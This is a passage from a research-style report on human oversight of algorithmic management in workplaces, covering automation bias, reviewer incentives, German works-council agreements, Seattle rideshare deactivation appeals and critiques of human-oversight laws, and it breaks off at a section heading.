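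The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Self-reports were unreliable, though. In the main experiment, how much people said they had relied on the AI was not clearly related to whether they had followed it.

### When people distrust a system too much

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites two early papers by Dietvorst and colleagues. The first, from 2015, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The second, from 2018, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

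Later research found more mixed results. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its answer. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. Research reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that people are most likely to reject good advice when the decision is risky and they are alert to possible errors.

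Personal relationships can also lead managers to disregard an algorithm. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys on performance ratings. When managers could choose whether to follow the algorithm, their wish to protect workplace relationships brought back the bias the algorithm was supposed to remove. This motive should be stronger on a warehouse floor than in a remote review team, because an appeals agent in another country has no such relationship to protect.

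In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both overtrust and distrust in a single experiment. They asked people to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The 236 participants from the US military academy West Point were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

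### Time and effort

People correct fewer mistakes when correcting them is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A manager faces a similar difference in effort if clearing a worker requires a written explanation but confirming a flag takes one click. At JFK8, issuing a warning needed approval from human resources and dropping one didn't, so the difference in effort should have favoured the worker.

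The evidence is less consistent on whether time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that earlier studies disagree and suggests that the effect depends on the task. An extra minute may help a lot when the reviewer needs to read 20 messages, but if the message that matters is missing from the file, even an extra hour won't help unless the reviewer uses it to contact the worker.

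### Who gets the blame

A recommendation can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new. From 2011 to 2013, bail judges in Kentucky could see a score for each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require low- or moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to leave jail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

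Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed another crime. Some judges may have treated the recommendation as official policy, which would have had the same effect. Interviews suggest that judges act out of calculation as well as trust. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found that judges in four large American criminal courts used risk scores strategically to cope with competing institutional pressures.

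The Kentucky recommendation favoured defendants, whereas most management software flags workers for possible penalties. Reviewers who make a wrong decision can blame the software only if they confirmed its flag. If blame matters as much as Albright suggests, reviewers will issue more warnings when the screen shows 44 minutes beside the words "first written warning" than when it shows only the minutes.

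Colleagues' behaviour probably adds to the pressure. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment with imagined workplace situations, found that going against the norm increases regret. In a team where everyone confirms flags, a reviewer would therefore regret an override that went wrong more than a confirmation that did.

The name a company gives its software can affect how accountable managers feel. In an experiment described by The State of Brand, managers reviewed documents with planted errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, a human employee called Alex or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. In organisations that already listed AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label reduced managers' sense of personal accountability by 9 percentage points compared with the "tool" label, and they caught fewer errors. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*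 reports that they were also 44% more likely to send the work to someone else for review instead of checking it themselves, and that greater trust in AI was not the cause. Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that employees felt able to shift accountability to the technology.

A reviewer who sends a document to somebody else hasn't accepted it, and the second reader might catch the error. But if the second reader assumes the first has already checked it, perhaps nobody will examine it properly.

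People don't always shift blame onto software. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the idea that employees who assess loans with an AI hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome than those who work with a human colleague. This idea is compatible with the other experiment, which compared an AI "employee" with an AI tool. People may feel fully responsible for a tool and less responsible for something their employer treats as a member of staff.

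### Rewards for agreeing, and for seeming to

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. The best could win a better-paid second job, and the experiment varied only what an evaluator could see. When the evaluator saw only their accuracy, the freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator also saw how often they switched, this fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

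The freelancers feared that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement, and they had some reason to. When Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate one another, they marked each other down slightly more for using the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

At the Polish job centres, being watched had the opposite effect, because staff had heard that the ministry would check their corrections. In both cases, people did more of what they thought the observer wanted. A company that tracks overrides may therefore get too few or too many, depending on which its reviewers believe will look bad.

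In many offices, managers are safer if they give the impression that AI works. Enriquez (2026), in *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months, beginning in spring 2025. They were afraid of losing their jobs, so they complained less. Their superiors wanted AI projects to succeed and could track how actively teams used the tools. Managers sometimes pretended that an AI tool had written an error-free draft when it had failed to produce a coherent one.

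These managers had noticed the failure and done the work themselves, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But their superiors would see another success for the tool, much as Amazon's would when a Polish team quietly corrected a forecast. Enriquez's article is an opinion piece about office software, not flags against workers, and it doesn't give the number of managers among the 50 who did this. It is better evidence that company reports overstate how well AI works than that managers accept wrong decisions about their staff. Still, a manager who is afraid to say a writing tool failed may be just as reluctant to say the evaluation software is wrong about a picker.

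Enriquez also recalls a 2019 message from an Amazon driver whose app had planned a route with no way in or out. The driver asked whether to follow the route and never deliver the package, or leave the route and get an automatic citation. The driver knew the software was wrong, so more training in spotting errors would not have helped.

### When accepting the flag is the better bet

Deferring to the system is sometimes sensible. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

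Even a reviewer with good judgement can have reason to confirm flags that look suspicious. Suppose the software flags 1,000 cases for a penalty, 100 of them wrongly, and the reviewer finds 60% of the wrong flags suspicious but also 10% of the correct ones. The suspicious flags then include 60 wrong ones and 90 correct ones. Since 60% of them are correct, a reviewer who only wants to minimise mistakes should confirm them all. Overturning them all makes sense only if an undeserved penalty is more than 1.5 times as bad as dropping a deserved one. If the software improves and only 20 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, the suspicious ones include 12 wrong flags and 98 correct ones, and an undeserved penalty has to be about eight times as bad to justify overturning them.

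The reviewer can also investigate before deciding, for example by asking the worker or checking the maintenance log. But the reviewer may lack the time or information to do this and have to guess, even when confirming a suspicious flag is the better guess.

This makes it hard to tell sensible deference from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. That could be complacency or a reasonable decision to check less. A reviewer who defers sensibly should revise their view of the system when it gets worse, but few physicians in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the decline without prompting. Reviewers who never learn how cases turned out are even less likely to notice a decline, and the professionals in the Commission's study complained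 about this lack of feedback.

### From the laboratory to the job

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used pieceworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task or relevant knowledge. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their normal work, which included all four that found no bias. Still, the harsh-score experiment shows that experts can also have this bias.

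Data on actual recruiting also show people correcting a system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured gender fairness with a score on which higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, but the candidates recruiters chose from those recommendations scored 0.791. Candidates chosen by recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813. The recruiters who used the AI deferred to it far less than participants in the résumé experiment, who deferred almost completely, perhaps because recruiters can judge which candidates suit a job and have a reason to care.

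*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, European Conference on Information Systems, 2025) comes closest to testing algorithmic management itself. It used an economic experiment to compare human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with human oversight. Its preliminary findings are that adding oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. These findings count against the idea that overseers only add errors, but they don't explain why an overseer accepts a particular decision.

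Workers' trust is also a poor measure of whether oversight works. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people work in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or hybrid management. As the title indicates, workers can stay motivated under an AI manager even when it pays them less.

Experiments leave out other pressures that may push real overseers in different directions. Participants rarely risk their jobs, and someone who does may check more carefully or do whatever the employer rewards. Participants also seldom know the worker, and knowing the worker would encourage leniency towards some people and perhaps suspicion of others. They don't usually have a queue of cases, which would encourage them to choose whichever answer takes fewer steps. Laboratory rates of deference are therefore a poor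 guide to how often a warehouse manager or a fraud reviewer confirms a wrong flag. The Amazon managers who fought the staffing software, for example, had their own targets at stake.

### What training can change

Training is most promising against automation bias, though the evidence is thin. In the targeting experiment, West Point cadets, who are taught about AI and decision-making, were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. But they had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, so they may have differed from the public before any training. In the résumé experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations, like those used in workplace bias training, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

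Reviewers can also learn from training how often the system is wrong and in which kinds of cases. That would help them judge when it is reasonable to defer to the system, but this knowledge goes out of date when the software changes, so reviewers also need regular feedback on how their cases turned out.

Fixing the other causes requires changing the job. Training can't shorten the queue or put the dentist appointment on the screen. A reviewer whose manager counts overrides as mistakes may learn to recognise wrong flags and still confirm them.

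An employer could find out which problem it has by giving reviewers the same planted errors in a training room and during a normal shift. If they miss the errors in both places, they may need better training or better information. If they catch the errors in the training room but approve them on shift, more training is unlikely to help.

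## What allows an overseer to say no?

The law and the research on deference suggest several conditions that might help an overseer overturn a wrong flag, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to reverse the decision | Amazon managers deduct minutes from time off task, but have much less influence over the rate | Direct |
| Time | Experiments on other tasks, with conflicting results | Indirect |
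| Access to the data and the worker | Seattle drivers whose accounts companies reopened after seeing new evidence | Direct |
| Competence | West Point cadets judged an algorithm's advice better than the public did | Indirect |
| Protection from reprisal | Managers describe reprisals, but the EU's protection for overseers is too new to have results | Absent |
| Targets that don't punish overrides | Freelancers followed AI advice less often when an evaluator could see them do it | Indirect |
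| Worker representation | Agreements that limited monitoring software in Germany and Norway | Indirect |
| Appeal to someone outside the firm | Driver appeals in Seattle and Washington State | Direct |

Evidence counts as direct here if it comes from real decisions about workers and shows what happened when the condition was present. It is indirect if it comes from another kind of task, or if nobody in the study had to decide whether to overrule a flag. Direct evidence can still be weak, for instance if it is three cases that a union picked.

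An overseer needs authority to say no, but authority may not be enough. The pharmacy managers who received power over prices did not use it for two months. How much of the harm a reversal undoes also matters. If a reviewer reopens a driver's account after three months, the driver has still lost three months' income unless somebody can also order back pay.

### What careful review costs

Suppose a delivery platform's software issues 1,000 flags a month and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month. (The platform and all the figures in this example are invented.)

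| Time per flag | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 | 0.2 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 2.1 |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 6.3 |

A reviewer can look at the flag and the worker's recent record in two minutes. Twenty minutes might be enough to read the messages and phone the worker. Requiring two people to agree on every closure, as Uber said its risk team did, doubles the staff time needed.

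If a reviewer costs the platform €4,000 a month, lengthening each review from 2 minutes to 20 costs about €7,500 a month, or €7.50 per flag. A driver who earns €120 a day loses €600 in a five-day suspension, so preventing 13 such suspensions a month would justify the expense. But the platform pays for the reviews, while drivers bear the loss from suspensions. Unless wrong closures also cost the platform money, it may consider two minutes sensible.

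The platform could save time by spending two minutes on every flag and another 20 on only the 150 most doubtful ones, which would take 83 hours in total. That works if a quick look reveals which flags are doubtful. It would fail for a flag like the one against the worker who had been at the dentist, because nothing in the file would make a reviewer doubt it.

Issuing fewer flags would also give reviewers more time for each one. If the platform stopped flagging delays on closed roads and the total fell to 300, reviewers with 100 hours could spend 20 minutes on each flag.

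Careful work on real cases can take far more labour than this. The Drivers Union, a nonprofit that represents rideshare drivers in Washington State, took on 479 drivers in the second half of 2021, about 80 a month. Its *2021 Annual Narrative Report* lists two full-time lawyers, two part-time lawyers and two paralegals in the legal department, which also had help from other staff. Building a case against a company takes longer than checking a flag, but these staff were also finding out what had happened, as a thorough reviewer would.

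Nobody has shown how many minutes are enough, and the experiments on time pressure disagree.

### Getting the facts, and getting someone to look

The Drivers Union's report describes three cases in which a company closed a driver's account. One driver, a father from Afghanistan, got no explanation. The union's lawyers found out that the company had closed his account over a driving incident on a specific midweek date. He could prove that he worked only at weekends, and the company let him back.

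That case depended on telling the worker what he was accused of. The company's own trip records should also have shown that he wasn't driving that day, so a reviewer could probably have found the mistake without him. But he noticed it as soon as he heard the date.

In another case, a couple from Gambia bought a car for $50,000 and planned to take turns driving it. A mechanic wrote 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form, and the company closed their account for fraudulent documents. They uploaded a corrected form and explained the error in an internal appeal. The company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and that its decision was final. When the Drivers Union sent in the evidence, the company reversed the decision and apologised.

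As far as the report shows, the couple had already given the company the essential facts, so more data on the reviewer's screen might not have helped them. The union may have presented the evidence better or reached someone with more authority, or the company may have taken more care because it knew a formal challenge could follow.

A third driver spent five months asking why he had lost his account. The company told him that customers had complained but did not name an incident. The union then discovered that the real reason was a problem with his documents.

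The union wrote its report for the city that funded it and naturally chose successful cases. These show that companies sometimes reverse their decisions once somebody finds and presents the facts, but not how often. The union also complained that companies were giving less and less information, often citing only a violation of "community guidelines" with no date or details, which slowed cases down.

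Competence may include language skills. In 2021 the union's staff worked with drivers in 14 languages, and the drivers it represented had 41 first languages. A reviewer who understands fraud detection could still misjudge a driver who struggles to explain a detour in English. So far there is only indirect evidence that training helps.

### Pressure from above

Two Polish managers described reprisals that explain why an overseer might keep quiet, but their accounts don't show that legal protection would help. A reprisal can be hard to prove, especially when it is a missed promotion a year later.

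Targets are easier for a company to change. If a manager excuses a picker's 15 minutes but those minutes still lower the shift's results, being fair counts against the manager. The company could remove excused minutes from both the worker's record and the shift's. No study has tested this, although the freelancers who changed their answers when an evaluator was watching suggest that people respond to what counts against them.

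Call-centre workers have described how such pressure is passed down. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 people in 2022 and early 2023. Of these, 22 were in Britain and worked for the telecoms company BT or for Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other firms. The other 12 worked for Teleperformance in Greece. Most of the 34 answered calls or did similar work, and only a few were or had been supervisors.

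At BT, software timed workers' calls, their breaks and the minutes between calls. A worker's "adherence" score measured how closely they kept to the schedule, and it fell if a customer kept them on the line a few minutes too long. A long call, like a conveyor stopping for a quarter of an hour, is a delay the worker can't prevent. The software counts it anyway, and the supervisor decides whether it matters.

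Supervisors decided differently, and workers contrasted lenient ones with micromanagers who insisted on every figure. One BT worker said that a bored manager might suddenly decide to monitor a certain statistic. Another had heard from someone in human resources that managers who wanted to get rid of somebody would find a way to do it through the system. A Greek interviewee, asked about such treatment, said it came from the supervisor, "not from a computer".

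Dencik and colleagues conclude that workers "see through" the technology to the company's culture, its business model and their relationship with the manager. The differences between supervisors partly support this conclusion. If supervisors using similar software treat workers very differently, the software can't be the only cause.

However, the study can't show that power matters more than technology. All the interviewees worked under heavy monitoring, so the study had no call centre without it for comparison. Some interviewees also blamed the systems themselves for their stress. And workers who met the researchers through union contacts may have been more inclined than others to explain their problems in terms of power.

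One of the few supervisors described pressure from BT's directors. When the directors decided that something had been a problem for a while, supervisors put all their effort into it, and the problem changed every month. A supervisor in that position may be free to excuse a long call in March but not in April, even though the software and the official rules haven't changed.

### A works council's veto in German logistics

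All the conditions so far apply after an overseer has received a flag. Worker representatives can intervene earlier, when the company decides what the software may measure.

Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling studied how this worked at a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp. In 2022 it was introducing software from "AnalyticsTech", a firm of about 50 people. Workers wear sensors, and engineers install others around the building. Each sensor produces 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second. An algorithm uses this data to recognise movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and the software then calculates walking distances, waiting times and bottlenecks. It could also monitor workers in real time.

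In Germany, a company needs the approval of its works council, which the workforce elects, to introduce technology capable of monitoring performance. The council can also examine how the technology affects workers' health and data protection. The researchers divided the software's introduction into three phases, with different people negotiating in each.

| Phase | Who negotiated | What they decided | Workers' influence |
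|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Central and site managers, the software firm, works councils | What the software was for and what it must not do | Strong, through the works councils |
| Producing data | Process engineers, data scientists, site managers, workers | What to measure, where and on whom | Some, because the engineers needed their cooperation |
| Using data | Process engineers, data scientists, site managers | What the results meant and what to change | Almost none |

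In the first phase, LogisticsCorp's central production managers wanted to understand why some sites and processes were slower than others. They presented the project to the Central Works Council, which represents the works councils at all the sites. The Central Works Council's IT committee checked the plans against data protection law, and AnalyticsTech commissioned a report from an independent data protection officer. The two sides agreed to test the software at four sites, provided each site's works council consented.

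After the test, they signed an agreement that allowed workers to refuse to take part. The company could use the data only in anonymous form and only to improve the work process, not to monitor anyone's performance. It couldn't measure anything during breaks.

The central managers also had to persuade site managers, who might have seen the software as a way for headquarters to control them. They promised the site managers suggestions for improvement as well as comparisons with other sites.

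The second phase took more human work than AnalyticsTech's advertising implied. Engineers asked site managers what went well and surveyed workers about awkward workplaces, faulty machines and waiting. With the shift leaders' help, they described every step of the work and chose who would wear sensors. They then took measurements for two weeks.

At this stage workers had some power of their own. Engineers said that workers who distrusted such measurements sometimes left the sensors off, removed them or deliberately worked more slowly. At LogisticsCorp, some called themselves "lab rats". Managers and the works council calmed them, mostly because workers trusted the council and their shift leaders, though few understood what the measurements were for.

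In the third phase, the engineers reviewed the results, which could include 500 charts for one project. They looked for anomalies, discarded implausible measurements and discussed possible changes with site managers. The suggestions included shorter walking routes, packing machines where people had to wait, and shelves that required less bending. The workers had no part in this. The company held no workshops where they could discuss improvements, and during the researchers' visit they saw themselves mainly as objects of measurement.

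The law limited automated management by giving the works council bargaining power. AnalyticsTech's software could have been used to judge individuals, but the agreement ruled that out, so the software didn't flag them. Engineers made the remaining decisions because the software couldn't determine which of its 500 charts mattered or what to do about them, not because of the law.

The case is therefore only indirect evidence about overseers. LogisticsCorp's system issued no warnings, so no manager had to override one. The case suggests that a works council can do more for workers at the start than a conscientious manager can do later by overriding individual warnings.

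But the agreement leaves some pressure in place. Krzywdzinski and colleagues report that management refrained from raising performance targets, but they expected management to use the best sites' figures to set targets for the others. A site manager who has to catch up with a faster site can push everyone harder without knowing any individual's figures.

### Would these companies have behaved the same anyway?

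Companies with strong works councils may differ from others in ways that also affect how they use software. They may be richer, more worried about losing skilled staff, or run by people who never wanted to measure individuals. LogisticsCorp's managers began without specific savings targets, and the researchers found that surveillance was not their goal. Even without a works council, they might have settled for anonymous data.

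The agreement is useful even when managers have good intentions. The software can still monitor individuals, and a future manager may want to use it that way but would have to change the agreement first.

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. At both companies, worker representatives protected employees' privacy and discretion against remote monitoring and workforce management software. But they relied on different powers, connected with co-determination (the right to decide certain matters jointly with management), the enforcement of data protection law, and established cooperation between unions and management.

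This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of German law explains the result. Doellgast told Greco (2023) that legal rights are "crucial" for workers to have a say, and that countries can provide them in different ways. But workers had strong representatives in both companies, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without them.

The British call centres suggest that union membership alone may not be enough. Many of the BT workers Dencik and colleagues interviewed belonged to a union, but they still described monitoring that had grown over the years. A union without a veto may have less influence than a German works council. The union may also have prevented something worse, which interviews with its members would not reveal.

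A Polish manager at Amazon thought French and British colleagues were freer to object. Because they all worked for the same company, its general character can't explain the difference. Works councils can't fully explain it either, because British warehouses have none with the powers of German ones. The comparison rests on one manager's impression, however, which is weak evidence.

A much better test would compare sites within one company that introduced the same software, where only some sites had a works council with a veto. The test would be stronger still if researchers recorded how the company treated workers before the software was introduced. Until then, the case for worker representation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

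### Taking the decision outside the firm

Evidence from driver appeals in Seattle and Washington State partly avoids the problem of unusually good employers, because the law applied to Uber and Lyft whatever their attitude to drivers. Seattle's ordinance took effect in July 2021 and was the first in the United States to let rideshare drivers challenge a deactivation through arbitration. A state law replaced it for deactivations from January 2023.

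Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *FareShare*, followed the procedure from inside the Drivers Union, which represents the drivers. A field representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages, emails and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it closed the account and try to settle informally. If they fail, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral member experienced in resolving disputes, whom both sides must accept. The panel applies a standard of "just cause", and its decision is binding.

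The panel can also award back pay. To estimate it, the union adds up the driver's earnings in the 84 days before the deactivation, divides by 84 and multiplies by the number of days without access. A driver who had earned $8,400 in that time and was locked out for 111 days would be owed $11,100, plus interest at 12%. (The driver is invented.)

Most cases settle before they reach the panel. The company's staff decide to reopen the account, but they do so knowing that someone else can overrule them. A reviewer inside the company may find it easier to argue for a reversal when the alternative is a hearing and a bill for lost wages.

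The published figures come from several sources and don't count the same things.

| Period | Who could appeal | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2021 | Seattle rideshare drivers | 479 represented, 140 reactivated |
| 2022 | Seattle rideshare drivers | 386 reactivated |
| July 2021–January 2023 | Seattle rideshare drivers | 1,420 cases, with about 80% of assisted drivers reactivated |
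| July 2021–late 2024 | Rideshare drivers in Seattle, then statewide | More than 1,400 reactivated, about $3.5 million recovered |

The 80% comes from Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*. It probably covers only some of the 1,420 cases, since Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe it as applying to drivers who qualified for representation. If it covered all of them, companies would have reactivated 1,136 drivers, but Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *2022 Year in Review* and the Drivers Union's report together count only 526 reactivations up to the end of 2022, or 37% of the cases. The study also includes January 2023, but one month can't account for the gap.

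The rate also comes from Seattle's original scheme. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues say the period ended in December 2023, but the study they cite stops in January 2023. The union has reported totals for the statewide scheme, but no success rate.

Reopening an account doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that more than half the cases involved "minor" issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned document instead of an original. If a driver renews an expired licence and gets the account back, the company may have been right both to close the account and to reopen it. Other deactivations were plainly mistakes, such as those based on false findings in automated background checks. Some drivers would have solved their problems without the union, and Lyft objected that the study ignored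 the company's other review procedures.

Still, many drivers in the study had already tried those procedures without success. Uber said that people controlled its "rigorous evaluation process", and had told the judges in Amsterdam much the same. The couple with the wrong year on their inspection form had received their answer from such a process at one of the companies.

Schwartz and colleagues also found that companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They concluded that companies were more likely to remove drivers of colour for problems that could be resolved. Company reviewers could not see this pattern in a single file, but an organisation that handles hundreds of appeals can.

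Half of the drivers who got their accounts back on appeal had waited at least 111 days. Spread over 1,400 drivers, the $3.5 million comes to about $2,500 each, far less than the $11,100 in the example, so many drivers must have received little or nothing for the lost time.

The state scheme also leaves out some of the hardest cases. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, drivers can appeal only if they lose access for at least three days in a row, and they can't appeal if the company alleges deliberate fraud, harassment, discrimination or assault. The four drivers in the Amsterdam case, whom Uber accused of fraud, probably couldn't have appealed in Washington.

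### Why reinstatement rates differ so much

*Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports from city data that companies in Chicago reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed. Comparing this with Seattle's 80% could exaggerate the benefit of outside appeal, because the Chicago figure is a share of everyone removed, including people who never appealed. A city where 1,500 of 30,000 removed drivers appealed and 80% of them won would reinstate 1,200 drivers, or 4% of everyone removed.

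In New York, reports conflict on whether drivers who appeal usually get their accounts back. The Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers appeal, said it had won back the accounts of more than 4,000 drivers in a year, 90% of the cases it opened. A survey by the legal advocacy group AALDEF found that 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had tried to appeal remained locked out, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*. The survey included people who had only contacted Uber themselves, and the guild may mostly open cases it expects to win. The guild's president also suggested that the survey's organisers had been victims of fraud.

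Comparing the schemes would require a city to publish how many accounts companies closed, how many drivers appealed, on what grounds, and how many won. Those figures still wouldn't show whether outside appeal makes the first reviewer more careful. If it does, companies should wrongly close fewer accounts over time, and a smaller share of appeals might succeed, so a falling success rate could be a good sign.

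### Appeals without an outside judge

Seattle took a weaker approach when it extended deactivation rights to delivery and other app-based workers in January 2025. Workers first have to appeal to the company that closed their account, and can then sue. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' notice for workers, *Deactivation Compliant*, explains that until June 2027 the city can investigate only whether the company followed certain procedures, not whether it had a permissible reason.

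By March 2026, 249 workers had asked the city about the law. City staff had helped more than 30 get their accounts back and made companies repeat the process more than 20 times, according to Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). These figures don't give a success rate, because the 249 had asked for information and had not necessarily appealed, but they show that even a purely procedural check can sometimes restore an account. A company that has to repeat a review properly may reach a different decision or confirm the closure with better documentation.

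From June 2027, Seattle will have much broader power to enforce deactivation rights. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, companies will have to investigate fairly before most deactivations, show that a violation was more likely than not, and keep penalties proportionate. A reviewer who doubts a flag would then have a legal reason to leave the account open, because the company would bear the burden of proof.

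The companies are fighting such laws in court. In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block Seattle's ordinance, and Uber and Instacart asked it to reconsider (Law360, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). A court has blocked New York City's law against removing rideshare drivers without notice or an investigation. Unions and workers' rights advocates have urged a federal appeals court to lift the block (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*). In November 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon were also suing the city over a law that would require them to be more open about removing delivery workers (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*).

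## Should the law rely on human overseers at all?

Seattle's appeal laws assume that a company's own reviewers will sometimes be wrong, but most other laws on automated decisions rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that lawmakers should stop relying on reviewers for this. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

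### Green's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Governments allow a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. People can't do this reliably.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the algorithm's harm in place.
4. It also reassures the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or abandoned.
5. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

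Most of the argument depends on the second step. Green relies on earlier research in which people deferred to bad advice or overrode good advice, as in many of the experiments on deference. This happens partly because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Police in London who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. The usual remedies do not fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

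Green cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of an algorithm's erroneous risk scores. So the second step is a generalisation about most settings. Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight.

A Wisconsin case illustrates the fourth step. In 2016, the state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. If it can, it has to be accurate and fair, and the judge's discretion doesn't make it so.

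Green adds that oversight would legitimise unjust systems even if it worked. If reviewers corrected every mistake in software that times toilet breaks, for example, it would be harder to argue that employers shouldn't time toilet breaks at all. This is true, but it applies to any safeguard that makes a system less harmful, including the tests and public approval that Green prefers.

### The moral crumple zone

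The fifth step draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filter that started the accident.

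In a more recent case, Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green points out that the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Whoever decided to use such a system was arguably more responsible for the arrest than the detective was.

Operators don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Months of investigation had traced the fault to the software before the press reported the overdoses. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident, and is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

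A wrong warning in a warehouse rarely makes the news, so few line managers will become crumple zones in this sense, but a milder version is possible. When Reuters reported on the 13,000 notices at JFK8, Amazon admitted that some managers had disciplined workers they should have coached. That may be true, but it draws attention to the managers rather than the targets they were enforcing.

Uber, by contrast, cited its reviewers' work to defend its decisions and didn't blame them for anything. Employers may find an overseer more useful as evidence that the process is sound than as someone to blame.

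### Does the argument apply to employers?

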